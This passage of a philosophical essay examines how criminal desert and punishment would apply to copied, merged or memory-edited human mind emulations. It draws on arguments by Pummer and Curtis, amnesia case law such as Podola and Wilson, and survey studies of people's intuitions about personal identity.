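Pummer calls the opposite answer Division Multiplies Desert. On this view, each product of a division deserves as much punishment as the person who divided, so E1 and E2 would each serve twenty years. Many people may easily accept the total of forty years, since two murderers would be in prison and neither would serve more than a murderer's sentence.

The view that each guilty copy deserves the full sentence is harder to accept when the copying continues. Pummer imagines a man who divides in a road accident. Both survivors then divide in accidents of their own, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 people, and on this view each deserves the full punishment for one murder. An operator could produce the same number of emulations by running one file 1,024 times.

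| Rounds of doubling | Copies | Time served by each if the sentence divides | Total time served if every copy serves it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 | 10 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 4 | 5 years | 80 years |
| 5 | 32 | 7½ months | 640 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | About a week | 20,480 years |

Some people will object that one murder is not enough wrongdoing to deserve 20,480 years of punishment. Pummer calls the idea behind this objection the Fault Restriction, the principle that total deserved punishment cannot increase unless there is more fault. Dividing doesn't necessarily add fault. The killer in his story has repented, so both people he becomes are repentant too, and none of them is to blame for the accident. Pummer thinks there would arguably be more fault than before if the killer had not repented and both successors woke up chuckling about the murder.

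This suggests a rule that full sentences for both copies are justified only if the copying added fault. The rule leaves unclear how to sentence E1 and E2 if they have repented. The total has to stay at twenty years, so either they divide it, which violates Irrelevance of Others, or the court gives up the claim that they ought to be punished. The rule is also questionable for copies that gloat. Two gloating emulations may have twice as much malice as one, but they haven't committed a second murder, and Hurka notes that vice consisting only of feelings, with no intention to act, deserves no legal punishment.

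Copying might add fault if Dana did it to escape justice. A legislature could make that a separate offence with its own penalty, and both emulations would remember planning it. But this penalty would be for the copying, so the court would still have to decide whether to divide or multiply the twenty years for the murder.

Pummer thinks that a believer in desert can reasonably reject the Fault Restriction. It is plausible in ordinary life, where nobody divides, but may be a poor guide elsewhere. That seems fair, and there is another reason not to be alarmed by large totals. Each of the 1,024 emulations experiences twenty years in prison, and no one experiences all 20,480. If any of them asked why it had to serve so long, the court could give the same answer it would have given to a single emulation. The total is disturbing because the state would cause so much suffering in response to one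 death. That is a reason for the state to be merciful, or to stop the copying, but it doesn't show that any copy deserves less.

### Giving up desert, or part of it

The remaining way to resolve the conflict is to deny that anyone deserves punishment in Pummer's sense. A court could then sentence E1 and E2 according to what their imprisonment would achieve. To keep the public safe, it would have to confine both, because each is as dangerous as Dana. Punishing only one, chosen at random, might suffice for deterrence if people in Dana's position feared that outcome enough. Hurka's comparative principle counts against choosing at random, since the two are equally guilty, but someone who rejects desert altogether has no obvious reason to accept that principle.

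Someone who believes in desert might instead say that desert doesn't apply when people divide. Pummer rejects this because the existence of a second copy would again mean that the first doesn't deserve punishment.

A less drastic option is to reject Pummer's version of desert, which says that wrongdoers ought to suffer even when they have repented and their suffering does no good. He acknowledges that someone could do this and keep a different view of desert. For example, desert might set only an upper limit, so that a court may punish a murderer for up to twenty years but needs some further reason to do so. E1 and E2 could then each be liable to twenty years without there being any reason to make them serve forty between them. Two repentant emulations that endanger nobody might serve very little. The limits would still add up to forty years, or to 20,480 in the extreme case, but that is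 much less troubling than if somebody ought to inflict that much punishment.

### Copies that merge again

Pummer thinks that anyone who accepts multiplication has a more serious problem if people can also merge. Nobody knows whether engineers could combine two emulations into one working mind, but his argument requires only that merging be possible in principle. The characters in his own example are made of thinking liquid metal.

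Pummer considers a case in which Angela and Barbara, who have lived exactly similar lives, merge into one person, Carol. If Angela and Barbara each deserved twenty years in prison, Pummer thinks Carol deserves twenty, not forty. He reasons that imprisoning Carol is as bad for Angela, in every way she has reason to care about, as imprisoning Angela herself would have been, and that the same is true for Barbara. So twenty years for Carol satisfies desert as fully as twenty years for each of them would have, and forty would punish both too much. It follows that if a thousand murderers who each deserved twenty years merged, the resulting person would deserve only twenty years.

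Now suppose Angela planned a murder and deserves twenty years, while Barbara committed one on impulse and deserves fifteen. A machine gives Barbara false memories of having planned hers, so the two are still alike enough to merge. Pummer maintains that Barbara still deserves fifteen years, because those memories came from the machine rather than from her own conduct.

To work out what Carol deserves in this version, Pummer compares her to two separate prisoners whom a judge has to give the same sentence, though one deserves twenty years and the other fifteen. The judge might choose the average, seventeen and a half years, or a little less if punishing someone too much is worse than punishing someone too little. If a million prisoners deserved twenty years and one deserved fifteen, the shared sentence should be longer. The average would then be less than three minutes short of twenty years.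 Pummer claims only that adding some number of prisoners who deserve twenty years would lengthen the sentence, and that the same applies when all the prisoners merge into one person.

In the last version, Angela divides into a million people, who all merge with Barbara seconds later to form Dorothy. If division multiplies desert, Dorothy deserves more punishment than Carol, because she comes from a million people who each deserved twenty years. By a plain average of what the merged people deserved, she deserves almost two and a half years more. But nobody did anything wrong during those few seconds, so it is hard to believe that Dorothy deserves any more than Carol.

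Pummer supports this judgement with an intermediate step. Suppose the million people merge with one another before any of them merges with Barbara. The person they become presumably deserves twenty years, just as Angela did. If that person then merges with Barbara, the resulting person should deserve the same as Carol. It can't matter whether Barbara joins during the first merger or just after it, so Dorothy should also deserve the same as Carol.

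Anyone who believes in desert therefore has to give up one of three claims: that Dorothy deserves no more than Carol, that the number of people who merge can matter, or that division multiplies desert. Pummer considers saying that division doesn't multiply desert when the copies are about to merge again. But a court that could run emulations fast enough might fit twenty years of punishment into the seconds before the merger. On this view, it would have to find out whether a merger was planned before it knew what the copies deserved, which Pummer finds implausible. He doesn't conclude that nobody deserves punishment, but he thinks the problem gives us some reason to rethink desert, and that nobody can avoid it easily or without drawbacks.

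### Counting acts instead of people

The philosopher Benjamin Curtis (2015), in *There's No Need to Rethink Desert*, thinks that we can avoid it while giving up very little. He points out that people always deserve punishment for something, though we often leave this unsaid when the context makes it obvious. If Suzy commits a murder and a robbery, she might deserve twenty years for the murder and a further six for the robbery.

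Curtis accepts that each product of a division deserves the full punishment for the original's act, but he asks how many acts a merged person must answer for. Carol, the merger of Angela and Barbara, answers for their two murders. Dorothy, the merger of Barbara and Angela's million copies, answers for the same two, because the copies all deserved punishment for a single killing. If a million separate murderers had merged with Barbara, the resulting person would answer for 1,000,001 murders, and Curtis agrees that this person should receive a longer sentence than Carol. So the number of people who merge can affect the punishment when they are responsible for different crimes, but not when they are all responsible for the same one. Dorothy and Carol therefore deserve the same punishment, and adding this exception to the second claim removes the conflict among the three.

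Curtis also considers the objection that only people's present situation should matter, not whether they once shared a body. Just before the mergers, Angela's million copies are in the same position as the million separate murderers, since each of them deserves twenty years. Curtis admits that this intuition has some force, but he thinks it comes from living in a world where nobody divides. In our world, a million people who each deserve twenty years for murder have normally committed a million separate crimes, so we have never needed to ask whether they are all being punished for the same one. This explanation is plausible. He adds that the intuition weakens when he compares diagrams of the two cases, but this is less persuasive because it reports only his own reaction.

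Curtis's reply removes the contradiction, but counting acts doesn't resolve every question about merging. Suzy's two crimes add up to twenty-six years. Carol also has two crimes to answer for, but Curtis follows Pummer in thinking that she deserves between fifteen and twenty years, not thirty-five. The difference must be that Suzy committed both crimes herself, while Carol continues two people who committed one each. So the number of people still matters, and Curtis needs to explain how it combines with the number of acts.

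Under Curtis's reply, merging can also shorten a sentence. If a judge had to choose one sentence for Barbara and all of Angela's copies just before they merged, Curtis accepts that their number should make it longer. Seconds later, only Dorothy is left, and their number no longer affects the sentence. He answers that the judge was deciding about many people before the merger and is deciding about one after it.

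In a footnote, Curtis suggests an objection that may be stronger, though he doesn't press it and grants Pummer's assumption for the sake of argument. He suspects that a judge who has to give unequal offenders the same sentence faces a problem of fairness, not of desert, because every prisoner still deserves what they deserved before. If that is right, we can infer little from the judge's compromise about what a merged person deserves, and Pummer's argument loses its support even without the Dorothy case.

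Neither reply reduces the total of 20,480 years. Curtis's principle supports that total, because it implies that each copy deserves full punishment for the act. He has shown that multiplying the punishment is consistent with desert, but people who find the total unacceptable have as much reason to object as before.

### Who would want more copies?

Even if the philosophical argument were settled, a legal system would have to consider how people would respond to its sentencing rule. The worst rule for deterrence would punish only the person who committed the crime and hold that this person ceases to exist on dividing. Noonan imagines a society in which people can divide at will and, as Parfit recommends, don't mind ceasing to exist if they have successors. Under this rule, the threat of punishment would do little to deter them, because an offender could divide and leave successors whom nobody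 may punish.

Dividing the sentence would weaken deterrence more gradually. If Dana arranges for 1,024 emulations of herself, each serves about a week and then goes free. The state still inflicts twenty years of punishment in total, but if Dana expects to wake up as one of the emulations, or cares only about how long any one of them will spend in prison, she faces a week in prison instead of twenty years. She might hesitate if she cared about the combined suffering of all the copies, but murderers are perhaps less likely than most people to care about that. Even one who did might think that a thousand free lives were worth a week of prison each.

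Giving each copy the full sentence removes this advantage, since Dana can't shorten anybody's term by making another copy. If she cares about her copies, she has a reason not to make any until she has served her sentence. A copy should inherit time served as well as guilt, so it matters when the scan takes place. If Dana serves ten years and is then destructively scanned to make two emulations, each remembers those ten years and has ten left to serve. If she is scanned after her release, neither has any left to serve. But an emulation started from a file made before she went to prison doesn't remember prison and has served none of the sentence, even if its original has served all of it. The principle that division multiplies desert would not protect that emulation, though procedural rules against punishing the same offence twice might.

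If each copy deserves the full sentence, whoever controls the file has a dangerous power. A government that hated Dana could run the file a thousand times and imprison every copy for twenty years. If a copy complained that its sentence was too long, the government could reply that it was getting what a murderer deserves. A private prison paid for each inmate would have a financial reason to do the same. The copies' best complaint is that somebody created them to make them suffer, not that their sentences are too long.

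A believer in desert can accept this complaint. Hurka treats deserved suffering as good only in combination with the wrong it answers, and adds this value to whatever value the parts have on their own. The suffering can still be bad in itself, and so can the existence of another guilty person. A reason to punish the guilty is therefore not automatically a reason to create more of them.

The law could forbid the authorities to copy an offender and bar them from punishing any copy they made unlawfully. Under the demanding version of desert, this would leave some deserved punishment undone, which Hurka would count as an evil in itself, and a greater one for a more serious crime. If desert only limits how much punishment is allowed, leaving the copy unpunished would not be unjust, although the authorities would still have to keep a dangerous copy from harming anyone. The law would need a similar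 rule for private citizens, because one of the victim's relatives could steal Dana's file, run it in secret and punish her repeatedly without going to court.

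## What if the scan predates the crime, or the memory of it has been removed?

So far, the copies accused of the murder have come from scans of Dana made after she killed. In case D she was scanned before the murder, so her emulation has no killing to remember. An emulation scanned afterward could be just as ignorant if somebody had deleted the memory, and a detective who questioned both might get the same answers.

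The science fiction writer Nigel Seel invented three criminal cases set in a future where uploading is widespread, and called one of them "The Self-Erasing Murderer". *The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading* (Prisco, 2012) gives the title but not the plot. The title could describe a killer who deletes himself and leaves behind a running copy made before the crime, in which case the copy may be innocent. It could also describe someone who deletes only his memory of the crime and is still the killer.

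### Crossing the road after the copy exists

Hardly anyone would want to convict the emulation in case D, but Walker's theory might seem to require it. If all Dana's copies are tokens of one person, the emulation from before the murder is as much a token as any other. Nekhaev, in *Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, reports how Walker avoids this result. In the example, Hitler has already been duplicated when the first Hitler jaywalks, the day before the Nuremberg trial. Walker holds that the duplicate isn't responsible for the jaywalking, because he did nothing to bring it about, and doesn't become responsible when the first Hitler kills himself. The duplicate is still responsible for the crimes against humanity, which happened before the duplication.

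Nekhaev tries three variations and works out what Walker would presumably have to say about each:

- The duplicate dies soon after the jaywalking, and the first Hitler uses the machine to make a replacement from himself. The replacement is responsible for the crimes against humanity and for the jaywalking.
- An army lorry nearly hits the first Hitler as he crosses, and he is so shaken that he orders a spare copy at once. He isn't available to be copied, so the scientists copy the duplicate. The spare is responsible for the crimes against humanity but not for the jaywalking, although it came into existence after both.
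- Seconds after the jaywalking, the chance copy from the lightning-struck tree appears. He isn't responsible for anything.

Nekhaev uses these verdicts against Walker's theory, though they are the right ones if copies can inherit guilt at all. But the replacement and the spare don't show that causal history matters more than likeness. Nekhaev calls the spare an exact copy of the first Hitler, yet it can't be quite exact, because it comes from a man who never crossed that road. Someone who judged only by memory would also blame the replacement for the jaywalking and excuse the spare. The lightning case separates the two tests, because the man from the tree seems to remember everything but has done nothing.

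The date a copy was made can mislead a court. Suppose a laboratory scans Dana in January, she commits the murder in March, and the laboratory scans her again in April. In May a technician copies the emulation that has been running since January. The May copy is the newest, but it is innocent because its history split from Dana's in January, before the murder. The emulation from the April scan shares her history up to and including the murder. Likewise, if the January emulation had committed the murder instead, Dana would be innocent.

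### A plan made before the scan

The January emulation looks less innocent if Dana had already decided to kill. In Pummer's similar example, "Divide and Rob", a man who knows he is about to divide intends that one successor, Lefty, will rob a bank and that the other, Righty, will write a cheque to a malaria charity. He divides, and each successor does as he intended.

Pummer thinks that whether Lefty actually goes through with the robbery can't change what Righty deserves. If Righty deserves punishment, it may be because he is the continuer of someone who formed a wicked intention, and the robbery is only evidence of that intention. Righty might also deserve punishment for failing to warn the bank or the police, if he knew what Lefty was about to do.

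By this reasoning, the January emulation may share Dana's guilt for planning the murder, but not for committing it. That seems right, because Dana could still have changed her mind after the scan, and the emulation had no part in her decision to go ahead.

Criminal law gives even less weight to the plan. In England and the United States, nobody commits a crime just by deciding to kill. For an attempt, English law requires an act that is more than merely preparatory, and many American states require a substantial step towards the crime. If Dana had only made up her mind by January, her emulation inherited an intention for which no court could have punished Dana that day. If she had already shot at her victim and missed, it inherited an attempt, whether or not she tries again.

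It matters whether Dana had acted before the scan, not whether the victim had died. Suppose she poisons his whisky on Monday, is scanned on Tuesday, and he drinks the whisky on Wednesday. The emulation's past includes everything she did to kill him, so it is as guilty as one scanned a week later. If it was already running on Tuesday night, it could also have saved him by making a phone call.

Conspiracy requires an agreement with somebody else, and before the scan Dana was planning alone. On Lewis's view two people shared her body even then, but they also shared a single set of thoughts, which hardly amounts to an agreement. After the scan there are clearly two people, each aware of what the other has in mind. If the emulation then unlocks the victim's electronic front door while Dana waits outside, they have conspired, and the emulation is also an accomplice to the murder. If it merely wakes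 up with the plan in its head and does nothing, the prosecutor would have to treat a shared memory as an agreement. Sebo offers the prosecutor little support, because the conspirators in his examples also act on the intention they share.

Pummer's point about warning the bank concerns desert, and the law is usually more lenient. In England and America, a bystander generally has no duty to report a crime that someone else is about to commit. But courts sometimes require people to deal with a danger they created, and if the emulation is Dana's continuer, a prosecutor could argue that it helped create this one.

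Copying can also be part of the crime. Suppose Dana has herself scanned so that one emulation, E1, can kill a hospital patient by tampering with his ventilator, while another, E2, looks after her savings. This is a lot like hiring a killer, and E2's past includes the hiring. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder if the killer succeeds and of a lesser offence if the killer backs out. A court that followed the analogy would let E2's sentence depend on what E1 did, and Pummer rejects that dependence. This is the old disagreement about whether luck should affect punishment, which also arises for ordinary people who hire killers.

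### Defendants who could not remember

Courts have dealt with human defendants who remember nothing of the crime. Guenther Podola, a German-born photographer, was accused of murdering Detective-Sergeant Raymond Purdy, who was shot dead in West London in July 1959. Podola said he had lost his memory of the killing and of his arrest. The defence attributed the memory loss to fear caused by violence during the arrest. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Podola to Be Tried*, a jury spent nine days considering whether he was fit to stand trial and found that he was.

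The jury didn't believe that Podola, who was later hanged, had amnesia, but the Court of Criminal Appeal also considered the law on genuine amnesia. It held that the defence had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that he was unfit to stand trial, and that a real loss of memory would not have made him unfit as long as he could enter a plea and follow the proceedings (Brown, 1960, *R. v. Podola*).

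Brown thought the main reason was policy. The prosecution had warned that otherwise nobody could try a drunk who had forgotten the evening or a motorist with concussion. Brown replied that few people would plead amnesia unless they faced the gallows, because a defendant the jury found unfit might be detained for life. He also objected that the court was assuming that forgetful defendants were guilty. The motorist might have driven recklessly because he was threatened by a passenger who then ran away, and without his memory he could never say so. Both replies have some force for human beings. But a murderer who can edit her own emulation doesn't have to fake amnesia, so the worry about abuse is greater in Dana's case than in Podola's.

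At the Nuremberg trial, Rudolf Hess, once Hitler's deputy, claimed to have lost his memory. The British prosecutor David Maxwell-Fyfe told the International Military Tribunal (1945) that, to his knowledge, English law had never excused anyone from trial or punishment for having forgotten the events, if they understood the charge and the evidence. The American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, complained that Hess could recall his opinions about medicine but nothing that might be criminal. Hess then announced that he had been pretending, for tactical reasons. Jackson was right to be suspicious of such a convenient gap, but in an emulation it might be genuine, since a careful editor would remove exactly the incriminating memories.

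In October 1964 two men robbed a driver at gunpoint in Washington, took his car and held up a pharmacy. The police chased them until the robbers hit a tree. One man died, and the other, Robert Wilson, fractured his skull and was unconscious for three weeks. He permanently lost his memory of everything from the afternoon of the robberies until he woke up, and nobody doubted his amnesia. A judge found him guilty of assault and robbery, and he appealed, arguing that his trial had been unfair.

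Wright (1968), in *Robert Wilson, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee*, sent the case back to the trial judge, without upholding or overturning the conviction, to examine how Wilson's amnesia had affected the trial. The judge had to consider how far the amnesia had kept Wilson from helping his lawyer and testifying, whether other evidence could fill the gap, how much the government had helped to fill it, and how strong the case against him was. If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson's memory would have supplied an alibi or another defence, the judge was to presume that it would have. If the trial had been unfair and a new one could not be made fair, the case would end.

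Judge Leventhal would have let the conviction stand. He saw little difference between Wilson and a man who had been too drunk to remember what he did. Judge Fahy dissented in the opposite direction, because he thought that trying a man who was "mentally absent altogether" from the events was like trying him in his absence. But Fahy wrote that the injuries would not relieve Wilson of responsibility if a proper trial were possible. The judges disagreed about whether the state could try Wilson fairly, and none of them suggested that forgetting made him innocent.

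If the scan missed Dana's last few hours, an emulation might be in Wilson's position even though nobody had tampered with it. A court that followed *Wilson* would then ask whether cameras, witnesses and the laboratory's records could replace what she would have remembered.

American courts have mostly kept to this case-by-case approach. In 1978 a federal appeals court refused to hold that amnesia by itself makes a defendant unfit to stand trial, as had every other court that considered the question, according to OpenJurist's *United States v. Swanson*. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* describes a later decision in which another appeals court listed factors similar to Wright's and included whether the amnesia is temporary or permanent. An emulation's amnesia could be temporary if somebody kept a file from before the deletion.

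Being unable to follow the trial is a different problem from having forgotten the crime. LCCSA's *R v M (2003)* describes a defendant whose lawyers said his short-term memory was too poor for him to follow the proceedings or give evidence. The jury still found him fit to stand trial, and the appeal court did not consider that finding perverse. An emulation with a similar fault might remember the murder perfectly but be unable to defend itself, because by the afternoon it would have forgotten the morning's testimony.

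A prisoner may also fail to understand the punishment. Alabama sentenced Vernon Madison to death in the 1980s for killing a police officer. He had two major strokes in 2015 and 2016, after which doctors diagnosed vascular dementia (Emory Law, 2019), and he argued that the state could no longer execute him. In *Vernon Madison, Petitioner v. Alabama*, Kagan (2019) wrote for a five-to-three Supreme Court majority that forgetting the crime does not by itself rule out execution, but that the Constitution forbids executing someone who can't rationally understand why the state wants to do it, whether the cause is dementia or another disorder. You probably don't remember your first day at school, but if somebody tells you that you misbehaved, you can understand why the teacher was angry. The majority couldn't tell whether the Alabama court had asked the right question, so it sent the case back (Route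 Fifty).

Most emulations would pass Madison's test once somebody told them what Dana had done. But so would the emulation in case D, which can understand why states punish murder. The test protects guilty people from a punishment that would mean nothing to them, and it can't show who is guilty. The other amnesia cases can't show that either. If Podola or Wilson committed the crime, the man on trial was the man who did it, whatever he remembered. With an emulation, the dispute is over whether it is the person who committed the crime, so these cases support only the conclusion that forgetting the murder doesn't make an otherwise guilty emulation innocent.

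### A memory deleted on purpose

An emulation whose memory of the crime has been deleted still has the crime in its past, unlike the man created from the tree in the lightning example, who seems to remember crimes that aren't in his. The table is based on the assumptions that copies can inherit guilt and that causal history determines which of them do.

| Emulation or likeness of Dana | Seems to remember the murder? | Does its past include the murder? | Verdict |
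|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned before the murder | No | No | Innocent |
| Copied after the murder from that early emulation | No | No | Innocent |
| Scanned after the murder | Yes | Yes | Guilty |
| Scanned after the murder, memory then deleted | No | Yes | Guilty |
| Scanned before the murder, Dana's memory of it then added | Yes | No | Innocent |
| Formed by lightning after the murder | Yes | No | Innocent |

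Under Locke's memory test, an emulation whose memory of the killing has been removed would not be responsible for it. If responsibility depends on psychological continuity, the emulation would still be responsible, because losing the memory of one evening doesn't break the chain of memories and character. On Shoemaker's view, the killing still counts as the emulation's own action if the emulation still has the grudge that motivated it.

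A more thorough deletion is harder to judge. If a technician took the April scan and undid every change in Dana's brain since January, the result would be the January file again, perhaps bit for bit. If causal history alone determines responsibility, a court should convict an emulation run from the rolled-back file and acquit one run from the January original, even though no examination could tell them apart.

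Wilson's case makes this seem less strange. When he woke up, his memories stopped before the robberies, and the judges still thought he could be responsible for them. But Wilson kept the same body, which bore the injuries from the chase, while nothing in the rolled-back file depends on anything Dana did after January. If guilt passes to a copy because it carries on the killer's mind, there is a good argument for acquitting this copy, just like the early scan. Deleting one evening is very different, because the rest of the mind that lived through the murder and the weeks after it is still there.

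If the edited emulation is guilty, the deletion might count against it in a trial. In his dissent from Wright, Fahy accepted that amnesia can be voluntary if someone sets out to destroy a memory, or at least knows that they probably will. He thought Wilson had done neither. Dana would have set out to destroy a memory if she paid a technician to erase hers of the evening. She shouldn't benefit from the presumption that her lost memory would have supported a defence, or everyone with a weak case would have a reason to erase their memory of the events.

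Still, the court shouldn't presume the worst, since someone who killed in self-defence might also want to forget it. Deleting the memory the morning after the murder, with no copy kept, looks like concealment. It looks less like concealment if Dana had nightmares for years and left the memory in a sealed file with her doctor. If the deletion was concealment, the law can punish it as destroying evidence. Adding years to the murder sentence would be a mistake, since the killer's later forgetting doesn't make the victim's death any worse.

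It also matters who ordered the deletion. If Dana ordered it before the scan, the emulation's past includes the order as well as the murder. But Seel warned, in a passage Prisco quotes, that anyone who gets access to an upload can hack it. An accomplice might erase the memory of the evening to protect himself, or a careless operator might erase it by accident. The emulation would then be in much the same position as Wilson, and should have the same protection.

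Deleting the memory of the crime does not seem, by itself, to reduce what the emulation deserves. It needn't prevent remorse either. Leventhal thought that a man of conscience could hold himself to account for something he didn't remember, if the evidence was clear. Nor does the deletion make the emulation safer, because the grudge is still there and the emulation can no longer learn from having acted on it. Deleting the grudge as well might make it safer and, on views like Khoury and Matheson's, would give it a better argument for a lighter sentence, but both benefits would come from the change in its character.

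If a copy of the memory survives, the court could offer to restore it. An emulation that refused could hardly complain that it could not remember. It might still have a good reason to refuse, because the restored memory could be the best evidence against it.

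## What do ordinary people and lawyers judge?

Several arguments about Dana assume that nearly everybody would judge an imagined case the same way. Locke thought everybody would hold the prince in the cobbler's body accountable for the prince's actions. The brain-transplant objection to animalism assumes that people would blame the man who wakes up with the criminal's cerebrum. Researchers have put similar cases to thousands of Americans, who disagree with one another more than Locke expected. None of the cases involves an emulation, so they bear on Dana only by analogy.

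### Who goes to prison after a brain swap?

Protzko, Tobia and colleagues (2023), in *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?*, describe John, who has just received a $2,000 fine and a twenty-month prison sentence for cheating on his taxes. Driving away from court, he crashes into Adam. Both fall into comas, and surgeons save them by putting each man's brain into the other's head. The researchers asked 1,500 adults, chosen to resemble the American population, who should pay the fine and how long each man should spend in prison. They also asked who should get to drive the car and sleep with the spouse.

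In an earlier version, 300 people read about Jane, who owed $2,000 for a loan, a promised gift to charity or a tax penalty, and then swapped brains with a woman called Anne. They decided which woman's bank account the money should come from.

| Question | Only the person with the original brain | Only the person with the original body | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose account pays the $2,000? | 21% | 50% | 29% |
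| Who pays the fine? | 35% | 26% | 39% |
| Who goes to prison? | 41% | 11% | 48% |
| Who drives the car? | 25% | 13% | 62% |
| Who sleeps with the spouse? | 26% | 21% | 53% |

The first row excludes people who would have taken nothing from either account. The other rows include only the 77% who understood that memories, such as a PIN, would move with the brain.

The bank account question probably overstates how many people think a person stays with their body. Protzko and colleagues counted money from Jane's old account as coming from her body. But someone who thinks Jane now lives in Anne's body may take money from that account because they think she still owns it. The prison question avoids this problem because it identifies each man by his body and his brain. Only 11% gave the whole sentence to the man with John's body, but only 41% gave it to the man with John's brain, which is much less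 agreement than the objection to animalism assumes.

The other 48% are hard to interpret. Participants could give each man anything from zero to twenty months, but the scoring used only the body's share of the total, so ten months each and twenty months each count as the same answer. Ten months each splits John's sentence between the two men, while twenty gives each man the full sentence, and a court would have to choose between these options for E1 and E2. Under either answer, a man with Adam's memories also goes to prison for John's tax fraud.

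People's judgments about obligations are an imperfect guide to their judgments about guilt. Someone else could pay John's fine but couldn't serve his prison sentence. Fewer people said the prison sentence went with the body than said the fine did, so answers about debts may not carry over to punishment. The prison question doesn't test judgments of guilt either, because a court had already convicted John before the crash. His case is closer to that of a prisoner who uploads halfway through a sentence than to that of Dana, who hasn't been tried.

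The brain swap also differs from case A in that it leaves two living men, each with a claim to be John, and moves an organ from one head to another. In case A, Dana's body is dead and no tissue goes into the computer. People who sent the man with John's brain to prison may have done so because he had John's brain or because he had John's memories. Only the second reason would also apply to convicting the emulation.

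People can also call someone a different person and still expect that person to pay old debts. In another study by Protzko and colleagues, 289 people read about a patient with a loan and an unpaid speeding ticket who needed new brain tissue after a head injury. The patient then lost either the ability to swim or all moral conscience. Participants thought losing a conscience changed the patient much more. But 87% of all participants still wanted the patient to repay the loan and 92% to pay the ticket, and the type of loss made no significant difference. Many of them may have used "a different person" to mean only that someone had changed a lot.

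Protzko and colleagues also gave the brain-swap scenario to 576 lawyers, accountants and bank managers, and to 679 other people. The professionals were more likely to make the man with John's body pay the fine and work the hours that John had agreed to in an employment contract. When asked where John was, 40% of the professionals and 32% of the others said he was in the room with his old body. The three professions did not differ. The researchers suggest that a rule based on bodies is easier to enforce because bodies are easier to identify. This reasoning would be little help with an emulation. The lawyers worked in fields such as estates, health, tax and banking, so criminal judges might answer differently.

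People's answers also depended somewhat on their beliefs about what a person is. In a further survey of 1,500 adults, people were more likely to make the body pay the fine if they believed in hidden essences. One sign of this belief was agreeing that someone who receives a violent criminal's heart could become a little more violent. People who thought mind and body were separate also leaned towards the body, perhaps because they thought a soul stayed in it. Jurors with these beliefs might acquit Dana's emulation because they think her essence or soul died with her body, while other jurors might convict it on the same evidence.

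### One person in two places

E1 and E2 cannot both be identical to Dana if they are two people, but this kind of problem doesn't seem to bother most people. In the first of six experiments in Weaver and Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, 100 Americans read about Derek, who steps into a machine on Earth that records the state of his body and brain. In one version, a man steps out of a machine on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. In the other, a second man also steps out of a machine on Mars and hugs Derek's mother. Nobody is left in the machine on Earth, so the second version is like case C, except that the copies have bodies.

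Of the people who read about two men, 70% said Derek had hugged both women, and 56% placed him on both planets. In a second experiment, with 101 people, the two halves of Derek's brain went into two new bodies. This time 73% said he had hugged both women, and 51% placed him in both recovery rooms.

In the other four experiments, each with 100 to 154 people, the men fetched things from the two planets. Between 70% and 80% of those who read about two men said that Derek had fetched both things. Most people still said so when the men spent a week apart, or when one gained five pounds while the other lost five. Weaver and Turri conclude that people don't ordinarily follow a rule that one person can be in only one place at a time.

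This gives Walker's claim that one person can have two bodies more popular support than his critics might expect. But in the third experiment, and those modelled on it, both men step back into their machines and are reunited as a single man on Earth. Even Parfit thought it natural to speak of one person when a mind divides briefly and then reunites, as Weaver and Turri note. When the men stayed apart, only a little over half of participants placed Derek in both locations, though the wording of the question also differed. E1 and E2 might stay apart for decades and develop different memories and beliefs. Weaver and Turri leave such cases to future research.

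Derek doesn't commit a crime in any of these stories. Someone who thinks he is on both planets might blame both men for something he did on Earth, but the experiments don't test whether people would, or how long a sentence they would give each man.

These answers might just reflect confusion. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* looked for inconsistent judgements across cases and for signs that irrelevant details swayed people, but found neither. Its explanation is that people think it takes very little for a person to survive. If so, many people might accept that Dana survives as an emulation. However, relevant details didn't sway the participants either, so some may not have been thinking hard about the stories.

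### When the offender changes

Parfit suggested that offenders may deserve less punishment as their psychological connections to the person who committed the crime weaken. Mott's *Statutes of limitations and personal identity* tested whether ordinary people agree. In the first of five studies, 275 people read about a man who drove home drunk without hitting anything. The police found a video of it either the next day or three to thirty years later. With longer delays, people were less willing to have him arrested and punished, and thought he was less connected to the man who had driven drunk.

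Mott's analysis suggested that this perceived loss of connection explained part of the decline. The belief that the driver had earned the right to stop worrying about arrest seemed to explain more, but that belief is very close to the judgement that nobody should punish him. Beliefs about deterrence explained almost none of the decline. In a second study, 277 people judged whether a friend was right to criticise the driver harshly, and support for the criticism also fell with time.

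The other three studies, each with about 245 people, kept the delay fixed. A student who is either a punk or a sporty fraternity type shoplifts a music player. By graduation he has either stayed the same or switched to the other type, and his theft is discovered four years later. People thought criticism or punishment less appropriate if he had changed, although his clothes and hobbies had nothing to do with the theft. Mott's last study found no sign that people were simply rewarding him for becoming a better person.

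This is closer to Khoury and Matheson's view than to Clarke's. It suggests people might be more lenient towards an emulation that had run for forty years than towards one that had spent those years in storage. But Mott studied only minor crimes, and thinks a murder might seem to define a person so strongly that time or new friends would make little difference.

*Parole and the moral self* (Gomez-Lavin and Prinz, 2019) used a more serious crime. It asked 120 people whether to parole a prisoner who had served eight years of a ten-year sentence for killing another driver while texting. In one version, he had kept his old values but meant to obey the law because he now knew the consequences of breaking it. In the other, his moral values had changed. On a scale from 1 (definitely grant parole) to 7 (definitely deny it), the average answer was 3.0 for the first version and 2.1 for the second.

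People also thought the second man less likely to reoffend, which would be a reason to release him regardless of what he deserved. But Gomez-Lavin and Prinz estimate that judgements about whether he was still the same person accounted for about two thirds of the difference in support for parole. In a second experiment, 181 people judged a parole board's decision and found a refusal harder to defend if the prisoner's values had changed.

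Their preliminary work may be more relevant to Dana. When asked directly about punishment, people strongly wanted to punish the offender, even for tax fraud and even when they thought the offender had changed substantially. The researchers therefore asked about parole instead. They also found that forgetting a crime did not excuse it, which agrees with court decisions on amnesia. They acknowledge that their measures did not separate responsibility from deserved punishment. Some participants may have thought, as Clarke might, that the reformed prisoner was as guilty as ever but had served enough time.

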